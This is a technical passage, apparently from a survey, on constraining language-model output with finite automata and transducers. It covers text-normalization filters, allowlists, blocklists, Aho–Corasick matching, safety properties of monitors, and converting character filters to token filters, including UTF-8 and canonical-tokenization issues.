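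Diffusion language models are another exception. They fill in a text over several rounds, predicting the token at every position separately in each round. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) combines these predictions with an automaton. The result is a chain in which each position depends only on its neighbors, so a program can sample from it exactly in each round. The predictions are still an approximation because they ignore how tokens at different positions depend on each other.

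Some recent speech recognizers keep the finite-state graph and run a neural network before it, as in *emg2speech*, or after it, as in the baseline decoder of *LightBeam*. Neither network can introduce a word that is missing from the graph. The finite-state parts of these systems forbid words mainly by leaving them out of the lexicon. An n-gram grammar with back-off and biasing toward a user's contacts only make some word sequences more likely than others. The language model in *LightBeam*'s baseline also cannot recover the right sentence if it is not among the 100 candidates the model receives.

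### Reading numbers aloud

Some of the first finite-state filters on neural networks were for text normalization, the step in which a speech synthesizer turns written text into words it can pronounce, such as "6ft" into "six feet". Sproat and Jaitly (2016), in *RNN Approaches to Text Normalization*, trained neural networks at Google that got more than 99% of English tokens right. But most tokens are ordinary words that need no change, and some of the errors were serious ones that a listener who can't see the text has no way to notice. The networks turned "£900 million" into "nine hundred million euros", "2 mA" into "two million liters" and "33 rpm" into "thirty two revolutions per minute".

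Sproat and Jaitly wrote a transducer for measurements and sums of money. Its grammar has about 150 lines, half of them mechanical rules such as moving the currency sign after the number. They added a list of about 450 units and currencies, and a transducer for number names learned from a few hundred examples. The grammar can accept more than one reading, such as "two kilogram" and "two kilograms" for "2kg", and the network chooses between them.

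The program composes this transducer with each written token. If the composition fails, the network runs without a filter. If it succeeds, the output side is a small automaton of possible readings, and any word that doesn't fit gets an infinite penalty. The program also permits unfinished readings, such as "two hundred" for "200 kg", but gives a large reward for reaching the end. The filter is therefore a hard constraint on each word but only a strong preference for completeness. The masking loop above would also require completeness, because it blocks the end symbol until the filter accepts.

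The filter corrected "33 rpm" and "2 mA". These are the error rates on test sentences chosen to contain many such expressions:

| Test set | Expressions | Errors without filter | Errors with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | measurements | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| English | money | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| English, not seen in training | measurements | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| English, not seen in training | money | 4.5% | 4.5% |
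| Russian, not seen in training | measurements | 12.3% | 14.4% |
| Russian, not seen in training | money | 16.8% | 20.4% |

The Russian results look bad mainly because of the reference answers, which came from an older rule-based system. Of the 50 cases that the filter seemed to make worse, 34 incorrectly had silence as the reference answer. In 67 other cases, the filter clearly improved the reading.

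Most of the remaining English errors were in expressions that the grammar didn't cover, such as "30'" for thirty feet. In three cases with Indian rupees, the grammar matched but the output was still wrong, as when "Rs.149" came out as "six". Sproat and Jaitly think the network probably never produced the right answer as a candidate. A program that masks forbidden words before it selects candidates should not have this problem.

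Zhang and colleagues reduced the manual work by learning most of the grammar from examples. To learn French number names, their program lists the ways to build 97 by arithmetic and the ways to combine the values of the words in "quatre-vingt-dix-sept" (four, twenty, ten, seven). Both lists contain 4 × 20 + 10 + 7, which gives the program a rule it can apply to other numbers. For dates and measurements, it collects patterns from the training data and drops the rare ones.

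On a test set of about a million English tokens, the learned grammar reduced the error rate for measurements from 26.7% to 11.5%, and for money from 10.2% to 7.6%. The 26.7% rate was so high because the test set treated expressions like "5 kilograms" as single tokens, which the network had rarely seen in training. On a test set that resembled the training data, the error rate fell only from 2.8% to 2.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

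Zhang and colleagues also looked at the measurements on which the filtered and unfiltered outputs differed. The network alone got 453 of them wrong, and adding the filter reduced this to 75. Most of the 75 errors were harmless, such as "forty five minute" for "45 minutes", which the network alone had read as "forty five millimeters". Only one changed the meaning, turning "4 kg" into "four grams". In that case the filter correctly enforced its permitted set, but the set itself was wrong, apparently because the program had learned a faulty rule.

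The grammar covers only certain kinds of expression and gave no protection outside them. It could not catch the rare cases where the network replaced a word with an unrelated one, such as "but" with "Sunday".

### Valid structures and several filters at once

Deutsch and colleagues tested how well a network learns a rule without a filter. They trained it to write the grammatical structure of a sentence as a string of brackets and placeholders, with one placeholder for each word. After training on all 40,000 examples, it wrote the wrong number of placeholders for about 7% of the test sentences. With the filter, every output was valid. Balanced brackets are not a regular language, so they used an automaton with a stack for that rule. The standard accuracy score fell slightly with the filter, but the scoring program ignores invalid outputs, so the unfiltered network's score left out many of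 the long, difficult sentences.

Their second task was to label who did what to whom in a sentence, subject to as many as seven automata. The program has to intersect the automata into one machine and remove its dead ends, because running them side by side and permitting any token that all of them permit can leave the output with no valid continuation. For example, if one filter accepts only "xa" and "yc" and another accepts only "xb" and "yc", both permit x as the first symbol, but after x they have no symbol in common. The size of the combined machine can grow exponentially with the number of filters.

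The intersection of all seven automata had 1,043 states. To avoid building it every time, Deutsch and colleagues first generated an output without constraints and checked it against each automaton. If the output broke a rule, they added that rule's automaton and generated again. About 80% of sentences needed no automaton, and the method was 5.2 times as fast as always building the full intersection. The constraints also raised the accuracy score from 81.5 to 83.0. With a large language model, repeated generation could easily take more compute than building the intersection. If the filters are the same for every request, it makes more sense to intersect them once in advance.

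### Requiring words

Filters can also require words. In *Automatically Generating Rhythmic Verse with Neural Networks*, Hopkins and Kiela use a weighted finite-state machine to make a neural model's output fit a verse form. Anderson and colleagues require captions to mention the objects that a separate program detects in a picture.

The masking loop handles such filters poorly. If a caption must contain "chair", the mask permits every word at every step and blocks only the end symbol until "chair" appears. The model may finish a sentence without the word and then ramble on. Ordinary beam search has a similar weakness. It drops partial captions that already contain an unlikely required word because they score worse than those that don't contain it yet.

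Anderson and colleagues keep a separate beam for each filter state. Suppose a caption must contain "chair" or "chairs", and also "desk" or "table". The filter has four states, for captions that meet neither requirement, only the first, only the second, or both. At each step the program extends every partial caption by every word and sorts the results by the filter state they reach. It then keeps the best few for each state, so each caption is ranked only against others that have met the same requirements. The search ends when a finished caption in the accepting state is more probable than every unfinished one.

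For one picture, the model alone produced the caption "A close up of a cow on a dirt ground". When the caption had to include the words "zebra", "zoo", "enclosure" and "standing", the model produced "A zebra standing in front of a zoo enclosure". On a harder set of pictures, requiring the correct object labels raised the share of captions that people judged at least as good as a human's from 11% to 22%.

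*Partially-Supervised Image Captioning* (2018) notes that the computation required is proportional to the number of filter states times the beam size. A filter with m requirements has 2ᵐ states, each with its own beam, so Anderson and colleagues used at most four requirements, which take 16 beams. The seven-automaton filter of Deutsch and colleagues would need 1,043 beams. A filter that only bans words can use a single beam, because any partial text that passes it is already permitted.

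Translators often need a system to use particular technical terms. Hauhio and Friberg (2024), in *Mitra*, compare ways to do this without 2ᵐ beams. One older method groups partial translations by how many required tokens they contain, and another divides a beam of fixed size among such groups. Some of these methods track the terms greedily, which can fail when terms overlap. In one example, the translation had to contain both "forest fire" and "forest fire regime". The greedy tracker counted the first two words of the longer term as the shorter one, so the system started the longer term again and produced "forest fire forest fire regime". An automaton that tracks both interpretations avoids this error.

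A constraint can force a term into the output, but it can't make the model use the term sensibly. The Finnish name for the violet tanbark beetle literally means "priest-slayer", and a model that has never seen it gives it a low probability everywhere in the sentence. The decoder may then put the required term in the wrong place. One translation had "limit and reduce the firebreak" where the sentence should have been about limiting a fire with firebreaks. Hasler, de Gispert and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Machine Translation Decoding with Terminology Constraints*, reduce such errors by using the model's attention weights, which indicate the source words it is translating at each step. Hauhio and Friberg instead translate the required term back into the source language with a similar model and put the result into the original sentence, so that the model is more likely to produce the term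 by itself. This consistently improved on earlier constrained decoders, but the gain over unconstrained translation depended on how familiar the model was with the subject and how good the list of terms was.

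## Building a filter as a finite automaton

The masking loop works with any deterministic filter automaton, but someone has to build that automaton from a rule. Most rules start as either an allowlist, which accepts only the listed forms, or a blocklist, which accepts any text that doesn't contain a listed string. Both are easiest to write over characters, even though a model's tokens can straddle the edge of a banned string.

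### Allowlists

For a finite list, the simplest automaton is a trie, a tree with one arc per character in which entries with the same beginning share a path. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (Xu and Bouyarmane, 2026) uses the example of a list containing "medical_billing", "medical_coding" and "medical_records". The trie has one path for "medical_" that splits into three branches, for 29 states in all. The last state of each entry is accepting. If one entry is the beginning of another, as "get" is of "get_user", its last state also has an arc leading onward.

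A trie is the smallest deterministic automaton for a list only if no two of its states have the same possible continuations. Xu and Bouyarmane describe the two automata as identical, but in their example, "medical_bill" and "medical_cod" can both continue only with "ing", and nothing can follow any of the three complete entries. Minimization merges such states and leaves 24 states. The mistake doesn't affect their filter, since both automata accept the same three strings.

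Long allowlists are common when a model must choose a software tool, a product category or a medical code. The 2026 edition of one American list of diagnoses has 74,719 codes. General-purpose filtering software has trouble with long lists. Xu and Bouyarmane cite a limit of 1,000 values for OpenAI's service and failures at around 120 for Google's Gemini. With the vocabulary of the model Qwen3-8B, their program took 30 to 40 milliseconds to prepare lists of 10 to 10,000 entries, and 67 milliseconds for 100,000. XGrammar, a widely used general-purpose program, took 2.7 seconds for the longest list, but was faster than their program on lists of fewer than about 300 entries.

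An allowlist can also be a pattern that matches infinitely many strings. "One or more digits followed by a euro sign" needs only three states, plus a dead state for everything else.

### Blocklists

An engineer builds a blocklist in two steps. The first is an automaton that accepts every text containing a banned string. The second is its complement, which accepts exactly the texts that the first automaton rejects. For the banned string "bad" and an alphabet of a, b and d, the complement has four states:

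| State | What it stands for | On a | On b | On d | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | nothing matched | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | the text ends in "b" | 2 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | the text ends in "ba" | 0 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| 3 (dead) | "bad" has appeared | 3 | 3 | 3 | no |

The arc on b from state 2 leads to state 1 because the new b may be the start of another "bad". On the string "babad", the automaton goes through states 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3, and rejects. If that arc led back to state 0, the automaton would miss the "bad" at the end.

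Swapping the accepting and non-accepting states of a deterministic automaton gives its complement, provided every state has an arc for every symbol. The swap can fail for a nondeterministic automaton. For example, a nondeterministic automaton for texts that contain "ab" can have a start state that loops on every symbol. After the swap, the start state is accepting, so the automaton still accepts "ab" by staying in that state. A nondeterministic automaton therefore has to be determinized first, which can greatly increase its size.

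### Many banned strings

A real blocklist may have thousands of entries. In *Efficient String Matching*, Aho and Corasick (1975) showed how to search a text for all of them in a single pass. They wanted to speed up a program that searched the titles in a library index.

Aho and Corasick's example uses the keywords "he", "she", "his" and "hers". The construction begins with a trie of the keywords, which has ten states. Each state stands for the beginning of a keyword, such as "sh" or "her". Every state except the start state then gets a failure link, which the automaton follows when the state has no transition for the next character. The link leads to the state for the longest proper suffix of the current string that is also the beginning of a keyword. From "she", the link leads to "he", because a text that ends in "she" also ends in "he".

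On the text "ushers", the machine stays in the start state on u and then moves through "s" and "sh" to "she", where it reports both "she" and "he". The state "she" has no arc on r, so the machine follows the failure link to "he" and takes its r arc to "her". The final s completes "hers".

The program finds the failure links level by level, outward from the root, so it can use earlier links to find later ones. Building the machine takes time proportional to the total length of the keywords. Following failure links adds steps to the search, so Aho and Corasick also precompute where they lead, which gives a deterministic automaton with exactly one move per character. For the single keyword "bad", this method produces the four-state automaton, except for the loops that make its last state dead.

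The earlier library program searched for each keyword in turn. It took 0.79 hours of computing time for 15 keywords and 1.27 hours for 24. The new version took 0.18 and 0.21 hours, most of it spent reading the text.

Redirecting every arc that completes a keyword to a dead state, and making all other states accepting, turns the search machine into a filter. *Flexible RNA design under structure and sequence constraints using formal languages* (2013) uses this construction to design RNA molecules that avoid certain sequences. The filter is small because an Aho–Corasick automaton for strings with a total length of n has at most n + 1 states (Belazzougui, *Succinct Dictionary Matching With No Slowdown*, 2010). A blocklist of 1,000 words with an average of eight letters therefore needs at most 8,001 states.

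If the blocklist is Aho and Corasick's four keywords, "he", "she", "his" and "hers", then "she" and "hers" are redundant because both contain "he". After minimization, the filter has three live states and one dead state, the same as a filter for only "he" and "his". It severely over-blocks, rejecting words such as "the", "when" and "other".

### One entry for many spellings

A plain blocklist containing "bad" misses "BAD", "bád" and "b-a-d". Listing every variant is tedious, and impossible if any number of hyphens can separate the letters. Composition avoids this by putting a normalizing transducer before the filter. The transducer converts the model's output to a simplified version, which the filter then reads.

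A transducer that removes differences of case, accents and hyphens needs only one state. One arc reads "B" and writes "b", another reads "á" and writes "a", and another reads a hyphen and writes nothing. Composing this transducer with the four-state filter gives a machine that still has four states but more arcs. In state 1, for instance, "a", "A" and "á" all lead to state 2, and a hyphen leads back to state 1. The engineer then keeps only the input side of the composed machine, which is a filter automaton for the original text. Users see the model's capitals and hyphens, because the simplified version is used only for the check.

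The order of the steps matters when a character has more than one reading. The digit 4 may be a number or a disguised "a", so the transducer should have two arcs for it. The text "b4d" then has two simplified versions, "b4d" and "bad". If the engineer composes this transducer with the blocklist's complement, the result accepts "b4d" because one of its readings is permitted. The engineer should instead compose the transducer with the automaton that accepts texts *containing* a banned string, keep the input side, determinize it, and take the complement last. The resulting filter blocks a text if any of its readings contains a banned string.

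A transducer that maps "bombs", "bombed" and "bombing" to "bomb" can handle inflected forms in the same way. *Don't Say It!* (2026) shows how a cruder approach can block too much. The paper tests ways to stop a language model from using forbidden words in the game of Taboo, where a player describes a word without using certain related words. One method finds the stem of each forbidden word and permanently bans every token that begins with the stem or is a prefix of it. Banning "car" this way also removes the tokens "ca" and "carpet". The paper notes that the method sometimes suppresses suitable words that share a root with a forbidden one.

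The paper's second method compares the stem of each word with the forbidden stems once the model has finished the word. If they match, the program goes back to the word's first token, bans it at that position and continues from there. This method allows "carpet", but the program can't show a word to the user until the word is complete.

Every spelling that a normalizer treats as equivalent can also cause over-blocking. If the transducer deletes spaces as well as hyphens, the filter catches "b a d", but it also blocks "grab a drink", since "grabadrink" contains "bad". A more careful transducer would delete spaces only between single letters. It needs a few more states to distinguish a letter that stands alone from one in a longer word.

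### Word boundaries

Aho and Corasick encountered a problem like over-blocking in text search, where a keyword can match inside an unrelated word. A librarian searching for "ion" would probably want "ions" but not "motion", so their program let the user specify whether a keyword needed a space or punctuation mark before it, after it, or on both sides.

A filter can include the same conditions. The following automaton blocks "bad" only as a separate word, over the alphabet a, b, d and space:

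| State | What it stands for | On a | On b | On d | On space | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | between words | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | the current word is "b" so far | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | the current word is "ba" so far | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | the current word is "bad" so far | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | no |
| 4 | the current word can't be "bad" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | yes |
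| 5 (dead) | the word "bad" has appeared | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | no |

State 3 is neither accepting nor dead. After "bad", the text can't end and no space can follow, but another letter can. With the full alphabet, this permits "badge" and "badminton". But in the masking loop, if the model writes "bad" and would otherwise add a space, the mask forces it to lengthen the word, perhaps to "badly" or to something meaningless.

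Word boundaries make the automaton larger, particularly if many punctuation marks can end a word, because each mark needs its own arcs. Aho and Corasick warn that the extra space may make the deterministic version less attractive. A normalizing transducer can limit this growth by turning all punctuation marks into a single boundary symbol before the filter reads them.

### Combining filters

A company might have one filter that blocks insults, another that blocks customers' names, and a third that limits output length. A text must pass all three, so the permitted set is the intersection of the sets of texts each filter accepts. Mohri and colleagues point out that intersecting two automata is the same as composing them if each is treated as a transducer that writes whatever it reads. The size of the result is therefore at most the product of the two sizes.

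How close the result comes to this limit depends on what the filters track. A filter that permits at most 280 characters needs a state for every length from 0 to 280. Its intersection with the first "bad" filter has about 840 states, close to three live states for each length, because text of almost any length can end in "b", "ba" or neither.

Blocklists combine into much smaller automata. Separate filters for ten five-letter words have six states each, so their product can have up to 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, states. An Aho–Corasick automaton for all ten words has at most 51, because the longest suffix of the text that is also a prefix of a banned word determines all the shorter ones, and therefore the state of every filter. Required words, as in the caption filters, don't have this advantage, because knowing whether "chair" has appeared doesn't help to predict whether "desk" has.

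A nondeterministic automaton can avoid some of this growth. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song et al., 2026) gives the example of a function with arguments x₁ to xₙ and y₁ to yₙ. A call is valid if it includes at least one matching pair, such as x₃ and y₃. If the x arguments come first, a deterministic automaton needs a different state for each of the 2ⁿ sets of x arguments that may have appeared. A nondeterministic automaton can check each pair in a separate branch. In the paper's measurements, the nondeterministic automaton grew in proportion to n, while the smallest deterministic one grew exponentially.

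The same researchers built automata for SQL, the standard language for database queries:

| Symbols | Nondeterministic states | Deterministic states |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 7,999 | 57,263 |
| Tokens | 31,858 | ran out of memory |

Over characters, the deterministic automaton is about seven times as large, which is still manageable. Over tokens, the computer ran out of memory before it finished building one. (Like paired brackets, SQL queries can be nested to any depth, so these automata cover only part of the language.)

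A program can use a nondeterministic automaton directly by tracking every state the automaton could be in. Dang and colleagues store the arcs as matrices of zeros and ones and update all the possible states together on a graphics processor. Their filter made generation 10% slower than no filter on a function-calling task, although the automata for that task happened to be deterministic. Nondeterminism also complicates probabilities, because a program that adds up paths counts a text with two accepting paths twice. Duplicate routes distort sums in composition in the same way.

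### Rules that depend on what comes later

At each step, the filter has only the beginning of the text, which limits the rules it can enforce. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied this limit for security monitors that watch a program's actions one by one and stop the program just before it breaks a rule. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point and cannot be repaired afterwards. A two-state automaton can enforce one of Schneider's examples, which forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file.

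"Never say X" is a safety property. Once "bad" has appeared, the text violates the rule however it continues, and a monitor can prevent the violation by stopping the output one character earlier. A monitor can't enforce "must eventually say Y" this way, because it isn't a safety property. If every answer about medicines must include the advice to see a doctor, an unfinished answer without the advice could still include it later, and stopping the answer would guarantee that the advice is missing. Schneider's example is a shop that takes a customer's payment. A monitor can prevent the shop from doing anything else before it provides the service, but the shop can still do nothing.

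The word-boundary filter falls between these cases. The text "bad" violates its rule, but adding "ge" repairs the violation. A monitor that can only stop the model would have to block the d in "bad", because the model might end the text there, and this would also block "badge".

A filter that checks one output at a time cannot enforce rules that compare several outputs. "The model's loan advice must not depend on the applicant's sex" concerns how the model answers different prompts, so no single answer can violate it. Schneider makes the same point about leaks of secret information, since whether one value reveals another depends on what the program would have done in other runs. A finite automaton also cannot enforce some safety properties, such as "never close a bracket that isn't open".

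Some monitors can do more than stop a program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. The paper requires a monitor to make every output obey the rule and to leave the meaning of valid outputs unchanged, much as Glukhov and colleagues define a filter. An edit automaton can withhold a program's actions until they form a valid sequence and then release them together. It can therefore enforce a rule that a program which does anything must eventually record an audit, provided that doing nothing also counts as valid.

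In the medical example, the filter would hold back the whole answer until the advice appears. If the advice never comes, the user sees nothing. When outputs are finite, this method can enforce any rule that a program can check on a finished text, as long as the rule permits an empty output. It doesn't work for actions that must take effect immediately. Ligatti and colleagues mention a program that sends an email and waits for a reply, which won't come while the monitor is holding the email back.

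Holding text back also conflicts with showing it as the model writes. *Edit Automata* (2003), an earlier report by the same researchers, considers monitors that must output each action of a valid sequence before looking at the next. If the program might produce any sequence, these monitors can enforce only safety properties, even if they can suppress and insert actions. A language model might produce any sequence, because the softmax gives every token a positive probability. A filter that checks a model's output from the outside and shows each token immediately therefore can't enforce "must eventually say Y" without altering some valid texts.

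The report also describes an exception for programs that are certain to finish properly. Suppose a program must close all its files before it exits, and a preprocessing tool has added commands that close them at every exit. The monitor can then safely let the program open a file, even though stopping at that moment would break the rule. A chatbot developer can get a similar guarantee by having ordinary software add the medical advice after the model stops.

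Because the masking loop controls the model's choices as well as checking them, it can also block the end symbol until the advice has appeared, as it would for a caption that must contain "chair". But this doesn't ensure that the model ever produces it. Dang and colleagues describe a model that keeps opening brackets, each of them valid, until it reaches the length limit without closing any. To guarantee a complete text, the filter must also block any token that would leave too few tokens to finish within the length limit.

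## Converting a character filter into a token filter

The filters in the previous section read characters, but a language model emits tokens. Most strings have several segmentations, or ways to divide them into tokens. With a vocabulary of b, a, d, ba, ad and bad, the model can write "bad" as bad, ba + d, b + ad or b + a + d. If a filter bans only the token bad, the model can still write the string in the other three ways. The number of segmentations can double with each extra character, so a banned string of ten letters can have up to 512.

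*Most Language Models can be Poets too* (2023) describes a writing assistant that enforces rules about words by filtering single tokens. According to the paper, this method "naively assumes that a filter can be applied to a subword". The paper offers Transformer-XL, whose 267,735 tokens are whole words, as a workaround, but most current models use subword tokens.

Converting the character filter into a token filter once, before generation starts, takes much less computation than spelling out every token at every step and testing whether the filter would still accept the text. Koo and colleagues mention an earlier system, Synchromesh, that goes through the whole vocabulary at each step. They consider this impractical with current models.

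### The detokenizing transducer

Koo and colleagues do the conversion by composition. They first build a detokenizing transducer, T_V, which reads tokens from the vocabulary V and writes the characters they spell:

1. Create one state, the root, which is both the start state and an accepting state.
2. For each token, add a loop that leaves the root and returns to it, with one arc per character.
3. Make the last arc of each loop read the token and write its last character. The earlier arcs write their characters without reading anything.
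4. Merge the beginnings of loops that start with the same characters, as in a trie.

For the six-token vocabulary, this gives four states and nine arcs:

| From | Reads | Writes | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| root | b | b | root |
| root | a | a | root |
| root | d | d | root |
| root | nothing | b | P |
| P | ba | a | root |
| P | nothing | a | Q |
| Q | bad | d | root |
| root | nothing | a | R |
| R | ad | d | root |

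The tokens ba and bad share the arc from the root to P. If each loop read its token on the first arc, the two tokens would need separate arcs with different labels.

The next step is to compose T_V with the filter automaton A. Koo and colleagues write the result as A∘T_V, with the machine that runs first on the right. Speech engineers put it on the left, as in H∘C∘L∘G. The composed machine reads tokens and accepts a sequence of them if A accepts the characters they spell.

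Composing T_V with the four-state filter for "bad" from the previous section starts at the root of T_V and the filter's state 0. T_V writes b without reading anything and moves to P, while the filter moves to state 1. T_V then reads ba, writes a and returns to the root, while the filter moves to state 2. After the program removes the arcs that read nothing, a single arc labeled ba leads from state 0 to state 2. The loop for bad ends with d, which takes the filter to the dead state, so the program deletes that path.

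Doing this for every state and token gives the complete token filter. Each cell shows the next state:

| Text so far | b | a | d | ba | ad | bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing matched (state 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | forbidden |
| ends in "b" (state 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | forbidden | forbidden |
| ends in "ba" (state 2) | 1 | 0 | forbidden | 2 | 0 | forbidden |

The filter forbids the token ad after "b" but permits it elsewhere. It also blocks d after ba or after b + a, so it rejects all four segmentations of "bad". The masking loop looks up only one row at each step.

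Koo and colleagues then determinize the composed machine, so that the program tracks only one state at a time. Determinization can take exponential time, but Cognetta and Okazaki (2025), in *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction*, prove that it is unnecessary if the character filter is deterministic. In that case, removing the arcs that read nothing is enough, and the token filter has no more states than the character filter.

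Koo and colleagues prove that the token filter accepts a sequence of tokens exactly when the character filter accepts the text they spell. The model still can't produce a permitted string if no sequence of its tokens spells it. For example, a filter may permit hexadecimal numbers, but a model whose only tokens are the digits 0 to 9 can't write the ones with letters. The transducer T_V is large but depends only on the vocabulary, so engineers can build it once for each model and compose it with any number of filters.

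The method also lets a token span more than one part of a pattern. In an example from Koo and colleagues, a model may call either of two functions. It scores two segmentations of "foo(123)" at 0.4 and 0.2, and two of "bar(456)" at 0.3 and 0.1. The segmentations scored 0.4 and 0.1 contain tokens such as "o(1", which includes part of the function's name, the bracket and a digit. A simpler filter might require a token boundary at each bracket, which would rule out both of these segmentations and make "bar(456)" the best output, by 0.3 to 0.2, instead of "foo(123)".

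Koo and colleagues describe the link between detokenization and transducers as previously unnoticed. However, Willard and Louf's 2023 paper *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* already credits Kuchnik and colleagues with a transducer method that produces automata over a model's vocabulary. Willard and Louf's own method, which they released in the Outlines software library, indexes the tokens that each state of the character automaton permits, without using a transducer. The index contains much the same information as an automaton over the vocabulary.

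### Characters that span several tokens

UTF-8, the usual text encoding, stores each character as one to four bytes. Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025) point out in *UTF-8 Plumbing* that a token may contain only some of a character's bytes. The symbol "∀" consists of the bytes E2, 88 and 80, and a model may write it as one token for the first two bytes and another for the third. Neither token is a complete character, so a filter over characters has no arc for either.

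Llama 3, the Qwen models and OpenAI's models since GPT-2 build their tokens from bytes without regard to where characters begin and end. Mistral's models and the first three generations of Gemma mostly use whole characters, but they have single-byte tokens for rare ones, so the problem affects them too.

This can be fixed by writing the filter over the 256 possible bytes. An arc for a two-byte character such as "á" becomes two arcs with a new state between them, and composition with T_V works as before. Firestone and colleagues tested this change in SynCode, a program for constraining models to a grammar. They gave a model 100 tweets and required it to answer each with exactly one emoji. The character version crashed every time, while the byte version never crashed and had an accuracy of 62%.

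Models can also emit bytes that don't form any character, which could let a banned word past a blocklist. If a model writes "ba", a stray byte and then "d", the filter finds no "bad", but the user sees "bad" if the display program drops the stray byte. The Unicode standard strongly discourages dropping such bytes, because joining the text on either side can change its meaning. It is safer to intersect the filter with an automaton that accepts only well-formed UTF-8. This automaton needs just eight states and a dead state, because every character follows one of nine byte patterns.

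*Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8*, a version of this work at the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, mentions that the researchers had used the theory to predict some of the bugs before finding them. Another ICML paper, *Pitfalls, Subtleties, and Techniques in Automata-Based Subword-Level Constrained Generation*, describes many subtle problems that arose in building such a system for Llama 2. Some were also present in existing libraries, and they can make a constrained model perform worse.

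These mistakes still occur. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) reused a component from another system that assumes each character lies within a single token, so their program rejected some valid text.

### The segmentation the model was trained on

A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, normally divides a given string the same way every time. This canonical segmentation is usually the only one that appears in the model's training data. A filter built with T_V accepts every segmentation of a permitted string, including ones that never appear in that data.

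GPT, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models tokenize text with byte-pair encoding. To build the vocabulary, a program starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens into a new token. The tokenizer applies these merges to new text, giving priority to earlier ones. In an example from Cognetta and Okazaki, the merges t + o, g + y, l + o, p + o and lo + gy, in that order, turn "topology" into to + po + logy. The "gy" forms before the "lo" to its left, so the tokenizer doesn't work from left to right.

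A finite-state transducer reads from left to right and has no built-in way to choose merges by priority. Cognetta and Okazaki instead apply each merge in the list, in order, to the whole string, which gives the same result as choosing by priority. A transducer with three states can do a single merge. For a + b, it replaces each consecutive pair a, b with the token ab and copies everything else. Composing a character filter with the transducers for all the merges gives a token filter that accepts only canonical segmentations.

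Cognetta and Okazaki prove that the automaton grows only polynomially if the program minimizes it after each merge. The usual bound on the size of a composition is much looser, because it triples with every merge. Growth at that rate would make the conversion impractical with 30 merges, and a real tokenizer may have 64,000. The method was still slow in their test, taking 229 seconds to convert a filter for all strings within one edit of any of 100 words, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

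A faster method is to build one automaton in advance that accepts every canonical sequence of tokens, then intersect it with the ordinary token filter. This took 0.45 seconds. The canonical automaton had 6,400 states but 173 million arcs, and took up 4.5 gigabytes. Since whether a token can come next in a canonical sequence depends only on the token before it, Cognetta and Okazaki were able to store mainly the forbidden pairs, which reduced the size to 450 megabytes. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* gives a simpler test for canonical sequences that doesn't require automata.

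A blocklist has to cover every segmentation of the banned text. Suppose the merges for the six-token vocabulary are b + a, a + d and ba + d, in that order. The canonical segmentation of "bad" is then the single token bad. Banning that token would be enough if the model wrote only canonical sequences, but *Canonical Autoregressive Generation* cites several lines of evidence that models sometimes write others. The ban may also make the model more likely to write ba + d. If an engineer converts the banned texts to canonical tokens and then takes the complement, the filter still permits ba + d. Taking the complement over characters first and then composing it with T_V excludes every segmentation of "bad". The engineer can still restrict the output to canonical sequences afterwards, since intersecting filters never permits anything new.

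With an allowlist, every segmentation the filter accepts spells a permitted text, so the choice of segmentation affects only quality. In Cognetta and Okazaki's example, the filter permits only "racecar", and the canonical segmentation is race + car. The model's probabilities don't account for the filter, so it may begin with r, which the filter permits. The filter then forces it to finish the word, perhaps as r + a + ce + car. The text is correct, but the model continues from a sequence of tokens unlike those in its training data, which can change what it writes next. A filter that accepts only canonical segmentations permits only race at the first step.

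There is good evidence that canonical filters bring a model's probabilities closer to those of real text. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* proves that its methods can only improve the fit, and finds that they raise the probability several models give to held-out text. It is less clear that canonical filters improve answers, and Cognetta and Okazaki didn't test this. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) cites research in which models coped well with input segmented very differently from usual.

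The choice of permitted tokens can affect accuracy. *Lost in Space* (2025) tested four model families on four benchmarks with five answer formats. Performance improved by 5% to 10% when the answers were tokens that began with a space. Including the leading space in an allowlist of short answers may therefore help.

Canonical filters can also save time. If an output must contain a fixed field name such as "Address", only one token is valid at each step of the name, so the program can append these tokens without running the model to choose them.

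### States that permit almost every token

A blocklist forbids very few tokens in any state, so each state has an arc for nearly every token in the vocabulary. The filter for 1,000 eight-letter words in the previous section has up to 8,001 states. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the converted filter could have about 800 million arcs.

The program can store the token filter in less space by keeping a mask for each state, with one bit per token. Each mask takes up 12.5 kilobytes, so the masks for all 8,001 states would need about 100 megabytes. The program doesn't have to store where each arc leads, because it can find the next state by running the character filter over the few characters of the token the model chooses. It could save more space by listing only the forbidden tokens for each state.

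Koo and colleagues use special labels that each stand for a large set of tokens, such as all tokens without a line break. A single arc with that label can replace nearly 100,000 ordinary arcs. For instance, a format that requires a heading followed by three to five bullet points can use the label for the text of each bullet. When a token matches both a special label and an ordinary arc, the program follows the ordinary arc and ignores the other path. In principle, this could rule out some valid texts. Koo and colleagues find that it works well in practice, since free text usually ends at a clear delimiter such as a line break.

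### Grammars with a stack

Unlike any finite automaton, a pushdown automaton can check paired brackets at every depth, because it has a stack, a list from which the most recently added symbol is removed first. The automaton adds a symbol for each opening bracket, removes one for each closing bracket, and accepts if the stack is empty at the end.

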